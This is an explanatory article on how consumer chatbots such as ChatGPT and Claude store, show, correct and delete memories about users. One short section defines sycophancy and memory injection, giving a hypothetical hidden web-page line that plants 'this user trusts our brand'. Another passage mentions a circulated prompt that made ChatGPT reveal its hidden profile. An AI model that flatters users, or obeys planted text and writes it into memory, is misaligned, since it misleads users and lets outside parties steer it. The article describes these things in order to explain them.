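# User-visible and user-editable memory in consumer chatbots since 2024

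## How chatbots remember people between conversations

In a consumer chatbot, memory is information about a user that the product keeps after a conversation ends and can use in later ones. OpenAI began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2024, and by September 2025 Google, Microsoft and Anthropic had added their own versions to Gemini, Copilot and Claude. A chatbot with memory may have access to details such as a user's job, diet, children's names and unfinished projects, even if the user mentioned none of them that day. The companies also provide settings pages where people can read, correct and delete some of what the product has kept. How much control these pages give users depends on how the memory works.

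### Why a new conversation starts from nothing

A chatbot's answers come from a language model, a very large file of numbers that software uses to work out which words should follow a given text. The company sets those numbers during training, when it runs the model over an enormous body of writing and then adjusts it to hold useful conversations. The file then stays the same, sometimes for months, and nothing a user types changes it. In the blog post *Training is not the same as chatting*, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) quotes an Anthropic engineer who described tens of thousands of servers all loading the same unchanging copy of Claude. Users often misunderstand this, and Willison had heard from people who wasted weeks pasting information into ChatGPT in the hope of training a better bot.

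Within a single conversation, the model appears to remember because the product resends the whole exchange at every turn. If a user's fifth message is "make it spicier", the model receives the four earlier messages and its own replies, followed by the new message. A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at one time, measured in tokens of about three-quarters of a word each. When a conversation outgrows the window, details from the beginning drop out. A new chat starts with a nearly empty window.

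According to *Tracking Conversations* (2026), a study of what chatbots expose about their users, the model's context window combines the provider's system instructions, the current chat and text from memory. Memory therefore requires no change to the model. The product stores some text about the user separately and places it in the window before the model answers. Willison calls the original version of ChatGPT's memory "a relatively simple prompting trick", which is a fair description of the principle, though the software that chooses and writes the text has since become much more elaborate.

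### One fact, from the first chat to a later recipe

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT for restaurants near a hotel and adds, "I am vegetarian."

A fact has to be saved to outlast the chat. In ChatGPT's original design, the model saved facts during the conversation by calling a tool, which is ordinary software that the model can run by writing a specially formatted message. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traced this process in data that 80 ChatGPT users had exported and donated. The model sent the text of the entry to a tool named "bio", which returned a confirmation. Sometimes the user had asked the model to save something ("remember that I'm vegetarian"), but the model could also save a detail unasked when it seemed useful for later.

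The chatbot saves a memory entry, such as "User is vegetarian", in a store attached to the user's account. The conversation it came from also stays in the chat history, so the fact exists in two places.

When a user sends a message in a new chat, the product has to select which stored text to give the model. It can supply a short list of notes in full, but years of conversations are too long to send every time, so the software searches them for passages relevant to the request. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* names it as the method behind Claude's search of past chats. If the search misses a relevant passage, a user who once said they don't eat chicken may get a chicken recipe, even though the fact is stored and nothing on the settings page looks wrong.

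If the software selects the right memory, it inserts "User is vegetarian" into the context window along with the user's request. The model receives both as text and suggests a vegetarian dish, such as lentil curry. The inserted sentence does not normally appear in the chat. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 account of ChatGPT's newer memory, describes a similar test, which checks whether a vegetarian who asks for meal-prep suggestions gets vegetarian ones.

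If the user later starts eating fish, the entry will be wrong until the user or the software revises it. The user can do this on a settings page or by mentioning the change in a chat. In newer designs, software that rereads recent conversations can also revise the entry. In OpenAI's example, "You're going to Singapore in July" should become "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the date has passed.

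Deleting a remembered fact is complicated because it can be stored in several places. In late October 2026, OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* told users to delete both the saved entry and the chat where the information first came up, then remove it from anywhere else it appears, including archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may still keep a log of the deleted entry for up to 30 days.

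### Three designs, and two things that resemble them

A saved memory is a separate entry, usually one sentence long, such as "User is vegetarian", in a list that the user can open. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* gives "Always give me vegetarian recipes" as an example of something to save. This design is easy to understand and inspect, but it misses a great deal. OpenAI wrote in 2026 that its saved memories had relied on strong cues, such as an explicit "remember", and compared the result to talking with someone who took a few notes and forgot everything else.

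Chat-history reference draws on past conversations, or on notes derived from them, and has no list of separate entries. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once mentioned liking Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. ChatGPT may take the earlier remark into account, but OpenAI says it does not remember every detail from past chats, and recommends a saved memory for anything the user always wants it to keep in mind. ChatGPT could easily miss a user's remark about being vegetarian if it came up only once, in a chat about hotels.

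The most recent design is synthesized memory, in which a background process writes a description of the user from many conversations and keeps revising it. OpenAI calls its process "dreaming". An older version of Claude's memory worked similarly, updating its synthesis every 24 hours. In this design, the vegetarian remark might become half a sentence about quick meatless dinners, merged with evidence from a dozen other chats. The user typically sees a memory summary, a page that gives an overview of what the product remembers but may leave some of it out.

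These last two designs are hard to separate in practice. When OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025, it said that ChatGPT could now reference all past conversations. In 2026, it described the same update as the first version of dreaming. The setting labelled "chat history" therefore already partly controlled the use of notes that a background process had written.

Custom instructions resemble memory and reach the model by a similar route, but the user writes them. They are standing guidance typed into the settings, such as "I am vegetarian; never suggest meat." Engadget's *ChatGPT can now remember all your past conversations* dates OpenAI's first tests of them to 2023. Custom instructions are by far the easiest of these texts to oversee because they come directly from the user, but the user has to think of everything in advance.

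Training differs more fundamentally from memory because it changes the model that everyone uses. But OpenAI said in its first announcement of the feature, *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), that it might use people's content, including memories, to improve its models unless they opted out through a separate data setting. Deleting a memory stops the product from inserting that text into later chats, but it does not retrain a model that has already learned from it.

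### What a user would need in order to oversee memory

User oversight here means a person's ability to see, correct, delete and block the information a chatbot stores and uses about them. Most of the major products offer a button or a page for each of these. These controls can work as labeled and still give users less oversight than they seem to.

Users cannot correct an entry they do not know about. The visible memory, which is what users can read in the settings, can fall well short of what the product stores. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory summary may omit details. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) planted facts about invented people in five chatbots and then asked about each fact directly. The answers revealed more facts than the settings pages displayed, and the difference averaged about a fifth of all the planted facts. In one respect, an incomplete display is worse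 than an obviously missing one, because a user who has read it may reasonably believe there is nothing left to review.

Even if a user can see a list of 60 accurate memories, they can't tell from the list which ones influenced a particular answer, such as a restaurant recommendation.

When a user changes "vegetarian" to "eats fish" in a plain list of memories, the new wording stays. In synthesized memory, the correction may not last, because the background process works from old chats that still contain the original remark and could restore it at the next revision. OpenAI's help page says that when a user turns memory off and later on again, ChatGPT may create new remembered information from the chats that remain, so old remarks are still available as a source. Whether a given product would overwrite a user's edit depends on how its software weighs the edit against older text, and Jarin and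 colleagues point out that the companies do not publish such details. The advantage of automatic revision is that it can fix stale entries that few users would correct by hand.

A chatbot can keep a fact after the user deletes one copy of it. Both OpenAI and Anthropic say that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it, and deleting the memory leaves the chat. Some controls, such as ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again", reduce future references to a fact but leave its source in place. To the user, this looks the same as deletion, because in both cases the chatbot stops bringing the subject up. Jarin and colleagues deleted all the memory and chat history they could in the five products, waited 48 hours, and still recovered some of the planted facts from every product, though the amount varied greatly.

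*Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) tested whether deleting an exchange from a model's memory removes all trace of it. The experiment gave Google's Gemma 3 models an experimental memory that recorded which stored data came from which exchange. Ramesh could then exclude one exchange's data and compare the result with a memory that had never held the exchange. The edited model disclosed fewer deleted answers than a model that was only told to forget. However, an attack could still distinguish the edited memory from the clean one, since the deleted exchange may already have influenced the remaining data. No consumer product is known to work this way, but the same problem applies to consumer chatbots. If a chatbot has noted that someone buys a lot of tofu and dislikes the smell of frying bacon, it could still infer that they are vegetarian after they delete "User is vegetarian".

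Defaults matter a great deal because users can keep a detail out of memory only by acting before they mention it. A person who mentions a diet while looking for a restaurant will not stop to visit the settings. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, from August 2025, announced that Gemini would learn from past chats by default, and Anthropic's help page of August 2026 gives the same default for Claude's individual plans. Of seven chatbots that Jarin and colleagues list, only Mistral's leaves memory off until the user turns it on.

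Stopping a chatbot from saving new memories doesn't necessarily stop it from using existing ones. A temporary or incognito chat adds nothing to memory but may still draw on what is already there. In ChatGPT, as of October 2026, the user chooses whether to allow this before the chat begins. Similarly, Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* reported in November 2026 that turning off Gemini's memory stops it from saving new facts but doesn't delete the old ones.

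### Sycophancy and prompt injection

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than accuracy or good advice warrants. For example, a chatbot might praise a weak business plan because the user is clearly proud of it. Memory could make this worse, since a record of a user's opinions and hopes also indicates what they would like to hear.

Prompt injection is text from an outside source, such as a web page or file, that a chatbot follows as if it were the user's instruction. This works because the page and the user's request both arrive as text in the same context window. A prompt injection that writes a false fact or an instruction into the user's memory is a memory injection. For example, a recipe site might hide the line "remember that this user trusts our brand", and the entry would stay in memory after the visit.

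### When the main providers introduced memory

- **February 2024:** OpenAI starts testing saved memories in ChatGPT with a small group of users. The wider launch follows in April, and free users have access by September.
- **November 2024:** Google lets paying Gemini subscribers save facts about themselves, as The Decoder's *Google's Gemini chatbot will now remember your interests* reported.
- **February 2025:** Gemini gains the ability to recall past chats, which Citron (2025), in *Reference past chats for more tailored help with Gemini Advanced*, announced for the same subscribers.
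- **April 2025:** Microsoft announces memory for Copilot on April 4, the date that Redmond Magazine's *Microsoft Unveils New AI Features to Personalize Copilot Experience* (2025) gives. On April 10 OpenAI extends ChatGPT's memory to all past conversations.
- **August 2025:** Gemini begins to learn from past chats by default. Anthropic gives Claude a search of past chats that runs when the user asks for it.
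- **September 2025:** Anthropic introduces automatic memory for Claude's Team and Enterprise customers on September 11, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic lets Claude remember previous interactions to streamline work* (2025). It later extends the feature to individual subscribers.
- **January 2026:** Google introduces Personal Intelligence, which connects Gemini to a user's other Google apps. 9to5Google later reported its spread from paid to free accounts.
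- **June 2026:** OpenAI begins moving ChatGPT users to its newer synthesized memory.

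## ChatGPT: from a list of saved facts to an automatic summary

In just over two years, ChatGPT went from saved memories to chat-history reference and then to synthesized memory, and parts of all three designs were still in the product in late 2026. By OpenAI's own measurements, each step made the chatbot better at using what people had told it. Each step also shifted more of the decisions about what to keep from the user to the software. OpenAI has added many controls, but a fact can now be stored in more places than in 2024, and no single control deletes it from all of them.

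### A list the user could read

OpenAI began offering memory in ChatGPT to a small share of free and paying users on February 13, 2024. It launched the feature for subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, on April 29, everywhere except Europe and Korea, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*. The examples in the first announcement were minor details of home life. In one, a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish, and ChatGPT later suggests a birthday card showing a jellyfish in a party hat.

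When free users got the feature that September, OpenAI said it had added a "Memory updated" notice to the chat because of feedback from the test. Users could hover over the notice to get a link to the full list, where they could read every entry and delete the ones they didn't want. This worked well for oversight because the notice appeared as soon as ChatGPT saved something, beside the message that had prompted it.

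OpenAI also said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive information, such as health details, unless the user explicitly asked. Its wording was looser by late October 2026, when it told users on its help page that sensitive information can appear in memory if they share it, and advised them to review their settings.

### Why OpenAI moved away from the list

OpenAI said in June 2026 that the list's two main faults were that entries went out of date and that a great deal of information was never saved.

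OpenAI illustrates the first fault with a user who once told ChatGPT, "I'm in Singapore and need a dinner recommendation for tonight." Back home in California, the user asks for takeout that is still open. ChatGPT answers that it is about 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommends the McDonald's delivery service there. The saved entry was true when ChatGPT wrote it, but the system never checked whether it was still true.

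The second fault was timing. ChatGPT could write a saved memory only during the conversation, so it had to judge then whether a detail would matter months later. People rarely say "remember this" about the housing they use for an underwater camera, but ChatGPT would need that detail when they later ask which flash trigger to buy. A process that runs afterwards, over many conversations, can identify which subjects keep coming up.

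The list could also fill up. In October 2025, OpenAI was still adding software to prevent paying users from reaching a "memory full" state.

### Past chats join the list

On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a subscriber's past conversations. In an interview for Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025), Christina Wadsworth Kaplan, who led personalization at OpenAI, compared the first version of memory to a notebook and said the company had now made it more automatic and "natural". For example, if a user had talked about training for a marathon, ChatGPT should be able to help with that in other conversations. But after the Axios reporter once asked for a vegetarian meal plan without lentils, ChatGPT went on remembering that the reporter didn't care for lentils.

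The default setting depended on where users lived. Subscribers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland got the feature on May 8, 2025, but it was off by default. Elsewhere, it turned on automatically for subscribers who already had memory enabled. Free users got a lighter version on June 3, with the same regional defaults, that provided only short-term continuity between chats.

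After the change, the page of entries still listed only saved memories, not the notes that ChatGPT derived from past chats. Users had a settings switch for "chat history" and could ask ChatGPT what it remembered, but they had no page showing those notes until June 2026, about fourteen months later.

On October 15, 2025, ChatGPT began ranking saved memories for Plus and Pro subscribers. It kept some "top of mind" and moved others to the background, based on how recent they were and how often the user raised the subject. An entry could therefore remain on the list without ChatGPT giving it much weight. Users could search and sort the entries, change any entry's ranking, restore earlier versions, or turn off the automatic management.

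On January 15, 2026, ChatGPT got better at finding specific details in subscribers' old chats and began showing them which chats it had used as sources. TechRadar's *After today’s big memory upgrade, ChatGPT can now remember conversations* (2026) tested it by asking, "What was I asking you a year ago?" and got a detailed breakdown that included a forgotten phase of questions about Nicolas Winding Refn's films. On May 5, OpenAI extended sources to all consumer plans and expanded them to include saved memories and custom instructions, as well as files and Gmail messages for some subscribers.

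In February 2026 OpenAI began testing ads for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. If users have ad personalization on, OpenAI uses their past chats and memories to help choose which ads they see, though it says that advertisers never see the chats or memories.

### Dreaming

On June 4, 2026, OpenAI made the background process, which it calls dreaming, ChatGPT's main memory system. The first version had supplemented the saved list since April 2025, but OpenAI concedes that it was never good enough to work alone. The new version is meant to work without the list.

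The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes ChatGPT's new memory as a prose profile with headings such as work, hobbies and travel, instead of a bulleted list. Users read it on the memory summary page. OpenAI says they can review the synthesized memories "through a summary of them", so the page summarizes memories that are themselves a summary of the chats. According to OpenAI's help page, a detail might be missing from the summary because it matters less, doesn't suit a summary, or comes from a source that ChatGPT doesn't list separately. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable.

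Plus and Pro users in the United States got the new system first, with twice the previous memory capacity. Cost had kept it from free users, but OpenAI says it cut the computing power needed to run dreaming for them to about a fifth of what it had been. Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* reported that free accounts would get memories made by this process for the first time. That doesn't quite match OpenAI's own record, since free users had received the light version in June 2025. The practical change was still large, because a continuously rewritten profile went from a subscriber feature to a standard part of ChatGPT.

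### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI tested how well three generations of the system could recall a relevant fact (such as which camera the user owns), follow a preference (such as a vegetarian diet), and answer correctly when the answer had changed with time (as in the Singapore takeout example). OpenAI presented the scores in charts, and The Decoder and Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization* give the numbers.

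| Task | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories plus early dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a relevant fact | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following a preference | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current over time | no figure reported | 52.2% | 75.1% |

The gains are substantial, and the largest between 2025 and 2026, nearly 23 points, was on staleness, the problem OpenAI set out to fix. But in 2026 ChatGPT still missed the relevant fact in about one test in six and failed to follow the preference in more than one in four, so it is safer for someone with a peanut allergy to keep mentioning it.

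These three tests are OpenAI's own, and the company explains them through examples without publishing the questions, so outsiders can't tell how closely they resemble ordinary use. They measure only how well ChatGPT uses the information it has, not whether the summary page matches what ChatGPT has stored or whether a deleted fact stays deleted.

OpenAI lists instructions such as "don't bring up Stan again" among the kinds of preference that memory should respect, but it gives no separate score for them. If ChatGPT fails to follow these instructions anywhere near as often as it fails to follow preferences in general, users can expect it to occasionally mention subjects they have asked it to avoid.

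### What each control does

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* described the following controls in late October 2026. Releasebot's *ChatGPT Updates & Release Notes*, a running copy of the company's announcements, lists no further change to them through December 2. The available controls vary by plan, region and device.

Users can correct remembered information by typing into a box at the bottom of the memory summary, by highlighting a passage and entering the right version, or by telling ChatGPT in an ordinary chat. The correction changes the remembered information but not its source, so an old chat that contains the mistake will still contain it.

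The "Don't mention this again" option tells ChatGPT to bring up a subject less often, but doesn't delete the source information. It can help a user who is tired of hearing about an ex-partner, but not one who wants OpenAI to stop holding the information. Users can easily mistake it for a way to delete information because it appears next to the controls for making corrections.

On June 12, 2026, OpenAI added "Delete and turn off memory", which deletes the remembered information shown in the summary and switches memory off. It doesn't delete past chats, so ChatGPT may rebuild much of the deleted information from them if the user turns memory on again. OpenAI says elsewhere that the summary omits some of what memory can use, but it doesn't say what happens to the omitted information when a user chooses this option.

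Some accounts still have two older switches. Turning off "Reference chat history" schedules the information remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. Turning off "Reference saved memories" disables both kinds of memory, but OpenAI says the saved entries remain on the list until the user removes them.

On every account, turning memory off still allows what OpenAI calls limited safety and security uses of context in rare, high-risk situations, which are separate from the personalization controls. There is a fair argument for this, since a sign of danger may emerge only across several conversations. But OpenAI doesn't say on its help page which information qualifies or how a user could review it.

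Sources appear below some answers and list material that contributed to them, such as a past chat, a saved memory, a file or an email. The user can open the item, delete the chat or saved memory, or mark the source as not relevant. This is the only control that connects an answer to specific stored text. OpenAI says that sources may not show every factor that shaped a response, so an item missing from the list may still have influenced the answer. If the user shares the conversation by link, other people cannot see the sources.

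Where OpenAI offers the option, users who preferred the list can return to it by choosing "Saved memories" in the memory settings, and can switch back by choosing "Try improved memory". Switching leaves the chat history intact, but OpenAI doesn't say whether switching also erases the synthesized description. Returning to the list doesn't restore the 2024 version, because ChatGPT may still save entries without being asked and, if the separate switch is on, refer to past chats.

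A temporary chat creates no memories. Before August 27, 2026, it didn't use existing ones either, but since then users have been able to choose a personalized version that draws on memories, custom instructions and connected tools. The unpersonalized version remains the default, and the choice can't be changed once the chat begins. Saving a temporary chat turns it into a regular one, so ChatGPT can then use its contents for memory, including sensitive details such as a medical symptom.

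On October 20, 2026, ChatGPT introduced locked chats, which are easy to confuse with temporary chats. A PIN or the device's own lock hides a locked chat from the regular history, protecting it from someone holding the phone. ChatGPT doesn't use messages sent while the chat is locked to personalize other chats, but locking doesn't delete anything it had already remembered. If the user permanently unlocks the chat, ChatGPT may use the whole conversation for regular memory. The Privacy Center, added in September, only gathers explanations and links to the settings.

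### Removing a health detail

Suppose a user planning a hiking trip asks ChatGPT whether high altitude is risky for someone with epilepsy, and adds that they were diagnosed last year. They later upload a letter from a clinic and connect their Gmail account. Some months after that, they decide ChatGPT should no longer have information about their epilepsy.

OpenAI's instructions send them to five places.

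| Where the detail may sit | What the user does | What remains afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Memory summary | Enters the change, or deletes everything shown and turns memory off | The chats, files and emails behind the summary |
| Saved memory, if ChatGPT made one | Deletes the entry | Mentions in past chats, and possibly a log for up to 30 days |
| Original chat, and other chats that mention it | Deletes each one, including archived chats | Any separate saved memory made from those chats |
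| Files in the Library | Deletes the clinic's letter | Chats that discussed the letter |
| Connected apps | Disconnects Gmail | The emails themselves, and past chats that already used them |

Custom instructions are a sixth possibility if the user ever typed the diagnosis there.

The third row is probably the hardest. Once ChatGPT had information about the epilepsy, it could bring the subject up unprompted, perhaps by warning about strobe lights in a chat about concert tickets. That chat would then contain the detail too, although the user never typed it there. Searching the history for "epilepsy" would miss an answer that mentioned only seizures.

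For the first row, OpenAI tells users to delete the item from the memory summary, but the only commands it lists for that page are correcting information, "Don't mention this again" and deleting everything shown. In practice, the user types a request in the text box to remove the mention of epilepsy, then checks that the passage has gone. It makes sense to do this last, once the old chats that could restore the fact are gone.

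OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. If the user turns off "Reference chat history", OpenAI schedules what ChatGPT remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days. It says only that changes to the summary itself, including deletions, can take time to spread through its systems. Users with saved memories may also have a version history from which they can restore earlier versions, and OpenAI doesn't say whether deleting an entry removes it from that history.

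It is worth asking ChatGPT what it remembers about the user's health, but a reassuring answer is weak evidence that the information is gone. ChatGPT does not search a user's history for every response, and the "Fast answers" that OpenAI introduced in April 2026 for common questions do not use memory. The audit by Jarin and colleagues also recovered some facts after they had been deleted.

Medical records that a user chooses to connect are subject to further rules, which have changed quickly. When OpenAI opened a Health space to a small group in January 2026, it said that conversations, memory and files there would stay separate from the rest of ChatGPT. The version that began rolling out in July also lets adults in the United States ask about their connected records in ordinary chats. Since September 14, new connections follow the user's general permission for plugins. Unless the user has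 changed that setting, ChatGPT can use the health data when relevant without asking each time, though it still asks before a sensitive action such as emailing a training plan to someone. OpenAI justified the change by saying that more than 70% of Health users had already chosen this. New users who would rather be asked each time now have to find the setting. OpenAI promises not to use connected records, or conversations that draw on them, to train its main models or target ads.

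OpenAI turns the new memory off by default for hospitals using ChatGPT for Healthcare. It tells staff not to enter protected health information when using the feature, because its contract for handling patient data does not cover it. The memory instructions for consumers contain no such warning for someone who mentions epilepsy while planning a hike, only the advice to use an unpersonalized temporary chat.

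### Losing control of the context

The early objections to automatic memory came from people who had liked the list of saved facts. In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photograph of a dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. The resulting image had a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay" in the background. When Willison asked about the sign, ChatGPT answered that it suited the setting and that he had previously mentioned being in Half Moon Bay.

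The same mechanism also spoiled one of Willison's experiments. He had been testing whether a model could work out where a photograph was taken, but had to rerun the test after realizing that ChatGPT could infer his location from earlier chats. He complained that getting good results from a language model depends on controlling what goes into its context window, and that old conversations were now entering it without his permission. With saved memories, he could browse the notes and delete the unhelpful ones.

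The security researcher Johann Rehberger had found that ChatGPT kept a detailed, hidden summary of past conversations and inserted it into each new chat. Willison read his own summary with a prompt then circulating among users, which asked ChatGPT to print the text under four of the summary's headings. The text described him as an avid birdwatcher with a particular fondness for pelicans, and mentioned his cooking experiments and his interest in the energy use of AI. It also included his phone model, the age of his account in weeks, his average message length, and a count of messages with "good" and "bad interaction quality".

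A chatbot's explanation of its own behavior is poor evidence by itself, but here it is supported by the profile, which lists Half Moon Bay as Willison's home. Reading the profile also softened his view a little. He had feared that an occasional silly request would have an outsized effect, but he found the summary quite sensible. He still objected to having no say in how it was used.

OpenAI has since addressed much of this criticism. Willison had asked for memory confined to a project, which is a folder of related chats, and OpenAI released that option on August 22, 2025. In *ChatGPT release notes*, Willison welcomed it as the feature he had most wanted. Chats in such a project can draw on one another but share nothing with the user's other conversations. At first, users had to choose this option when they created the project. Since August 2026, they can change the setting later unless they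 have shared the project. Users can now read their profile in the memory summary instead of using the trick prompt, though none of the headings that The Decoder lists, such as work and travel, appears to cover the message-quality counts.

A project with its own memory, an unpersonalized temporary chat, or the saved list with chat history switched off would have kept the sign out of the dog picture, but each requires the user to foresee the problem before requesting it. Sources might have revealed the connection afterwards, if ChatGPT had listed the right chat. In 2025 Willison understood that archiving a conversation would keep it from influencing later ones. That now looks doubtful, because OpenAI now tells users who want a fact removed to look in their archived chats too.

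Others have objected to losing the list as a tool. In *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user says they used saved memories as a "lightweight configuration layer", and that this was a large part of why they had stayed with ChatGPT over Claude. One thread can't show how common this is, but the loss is real, because instructions of this kind depend on wording that stays the same. Users whose accounts have the option can still switch back to the older system, which OpenAI now labels "legacy".

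## Claude: search on request, then memory sorted by topic

ChatGPT's memory began as a list that users could read and moved toward a profile written in the background, while Claude's began in August 2025 as a search of old chats that ran only when the user asked. Anthropic then added a daily summary, and in July 2026 replaced it with separate entries that users can open, edit and delete. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record the main steps. Claude's Pro and Max plans are paid plans for individuals, and its Team and Enterprise plans are for organizations.

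| Date | What changed | Who got it |
|---|---|---|
| August 11, 2025 | Search of past chats | Max, Team and Enterprise |
| September 11, 2025 | Daily summary, with a separate memory for each project | Team, then Enterprise a week later |
| October 23, 2025 | Daily summary | Max, then Pro over the next two weeks |
| March 2, 2026 | Daily summary | Free users |
| July 10, 2026 | Separate entries replace the summary | Most accounts; a few organizations still had the summary in November |
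| August 25, 2026 | Editable topics and a setting for sensitive subjects | Accounts with the new memory |

### A search the user can see

At launch, each conversation with Claude started without any information from earlier ones. If a user asked, "What did we decide about the kitchen tiles?", Claude could use one tool to search old chats by keyword or another to fetch chats from a certain period, such as last week. Willison, in *Claude Memory*, confirmed that both tools existed by asking Claude to list the ones it had. BGR's *Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations* reported that an Anthropic spokesperson said at the launch that the search was not persistent memory and would not build a profile of the user.

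Each search appears in the conversation as a tool call, so the user can see whether Claude consulted old chats for a particular answer, which a settings page can't show. If Claude recommends cork flooring just after searching for "kitchen", the user knows where to look for the reason. By November 2026, Claude also gave citations that linked to the chats it had found, with an option to delete them.

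ChatGPT instead inserted details of past conversations at the start of every new one. Any answer might depend on them, and the user couldn't tell which answers did. That was how Willison's home town ended up on a sign behind his dog. A visible search for his location would have shown him the source immediately, though even a tool call doesn't show how much the results affect the answer.

When a model gets stuck on a programming bug, Willison starts a fresh chat to get rid of the failed attempts, and he had worried that automatic memory would bring them back. He was partly reassured to learn that ChatGPT's record of recent conversations contained only the user's messages.

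Searching on request depends on the user thinking of it, and few people would do so before asking for a dinner idea.

### The daily summary

On September 11, 2025, the developer Shlok Khemani, who had analyzed the memory systems of several chatbots, published an essay describing Claude's design as the opposite of ChatGPT's. Anthropic announced a memory summary for Claude the same day. A background process condensed the user's chats into the summary, revised it every 24 hours, and supplied it to each new conversation outside a project. Unlike the earlier search feature, this kind of memory did not show users a tool call when it was in use, but they could read the summary in their settings.

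In *Lessons from Studying Every Memory System*, Khemani (2026) estimated that Claude's summary was about 1,000 tokens of complete sentences, while ChatGPT's profile was nearly 4,000 tokens of dense notes, refreshed every few days. These are one outsider's observations, but they illustrate a choice about how to use computation, since a longer profile takes more to process in every conversation and frequent revisions take more to produce. Claude's page or two of ordinary sentences is also much easier to read for a user checking the contents. Claude's settings displayed the profile itself, whereas the page OpenAI added to ChatGPT in June 2026 displays a summary of ChatGPT's profile.

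Users corrected the summary by telling Claude what to change. According to Khemani, Claude then rewrote the summary and kept the correction on a separate list, where the user could later delete it. This was a sensible way to protect corrections, because Claude had the user's instruction as well as the old chats when it next revised the summary.

Before offering the summary to individuals, Anthropic tested whether memory could reinforce harmful patterns, make Claude too accommodating, or help people get around its safeguards. An update to *Bringing memory to teams* says the company found responses that needed work and adjusted how memory functioned, but it gives no test results.

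### Separate topics

Claude now writes to memory during the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a project deadline that moves to September. If the user mentions the change in one chat, the next chat already has the new date, whereas the summary could take a day to update. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's tool for longer tasks such as preparing a budget, uses the same memory when it runs in the cloud.

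The settings list these memories as short files under "Topics". Users had been able to see them for a few weeks before the August announcement, according to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*. A user can open a file and delete it, or correct a detail, such as an employer's old name, for all later conversations. To edit a file, the user describes the change in a prompt box, according to Engadget's *How to edit Claude's memory*. Claude then rewrites the file, so the result is worth rereading.

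This is close to ChatGPT's original list, and it makes the stored text easy to inspect. In tests that spanned the July change, Jarin and colleagues found that Claude stored 31.3% of the facts they planted and displayed 25.3%, so the display seems fairly complete.

It is harder to tell when Claude saves or uses an ordinary topic. ChatGPT's list came with a "Memory updated" notice, but on its November help page Anthropic describes a recurring notice only for sensitive subjects, and citations only for searches. The only general signal is a crossed-out icon on chats with memory switched off.

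### Sensitive subjects

By default, Claude doesn't save topics about the user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or similar matters. The first time it doesn't save something for this reason, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on "Include sensitive topics in memory". A user with a gluten allergy might turn this on so that Claude could take the allergy into account whenever it plans meals.

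Once the setting is on, a notice appears above the message box each time Claude saves something sensitive. Older versions of the mobile app can't show the notice, so Claude doesn't save sensitive topics there. Turning the setting on doesn't add anything from earlier chats, and turning it off removes the sensitive items already saved. These protections are stronger than ChatGPT's because the user agrees in advance and then learns about each entry during the conversation.

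Claude never saves government ID numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history or immigration status, even if the user asks, and it tells the user when it refuses. In November 2026, Anthropic began letting some US subscribers link their bank accounts. Anthropic says it designed Claude not to save anything from chats that use those accounts and not to search those chats later.

The opt-in is a single switch, however. A person who wants Claude to remember an allergy must also allow it to save remarks about religion and politics, then delete the unwanted ones as the notices appear. A company's list of sensitive subjects also may not match what its users want forgotten. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people who had wanted an AI to forget something they had told it, and sorts the information into 15 categories. Some of these, such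 as emotionally vulnerable experiences, go beyond the usual legal and platform lists. Someone might regret a long message about a breakup much more than a passing remark about voting, but Anthropic's list doesn't clearly cover the breakup.

Xu and colleagues surveyed only people who had already wanted something forgotten, so their results can't show how common the wish is. They also built a prototype that lets users choose categories in advance and, by default, keeps any conversation that touches on them out of memory. The 15 people who tried it said it was easier to use and trust than deleting memories afterwards. The test was small and run by the prototype's designers, but choosing by category would solve the problem of the allergy and the politics.

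Claude's rules on sensitive subjects cover what it writes to memory, but the original chats stay in the history. On a paid plan, Claude can still find a conversation about a diagnosis by searching for it. TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* therefore advised people who want to limit Claude's access to their past to review both the memory and search settings.

### Projects, pauses and incognito chats

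When Anthropic launched memory in 2025, it gave each Claude project a separate memory and called the separation a "safety guardrail" for sensitive conversations. Anthropic still described project memories as separate in August 2026.

By November the default had changed. Chats inside a project now use the user's general memory alongside the project's own, and chats outside can use what Claude saved in the project. One project still can't use another's memory directly. To restore full separation, the user has to turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page. Otherwise, a freelancer with one project per client could see a client's plans appear in an unrelated chat. Engadget's September guide described Claude's project memory as separate, which was out of date within about two months.

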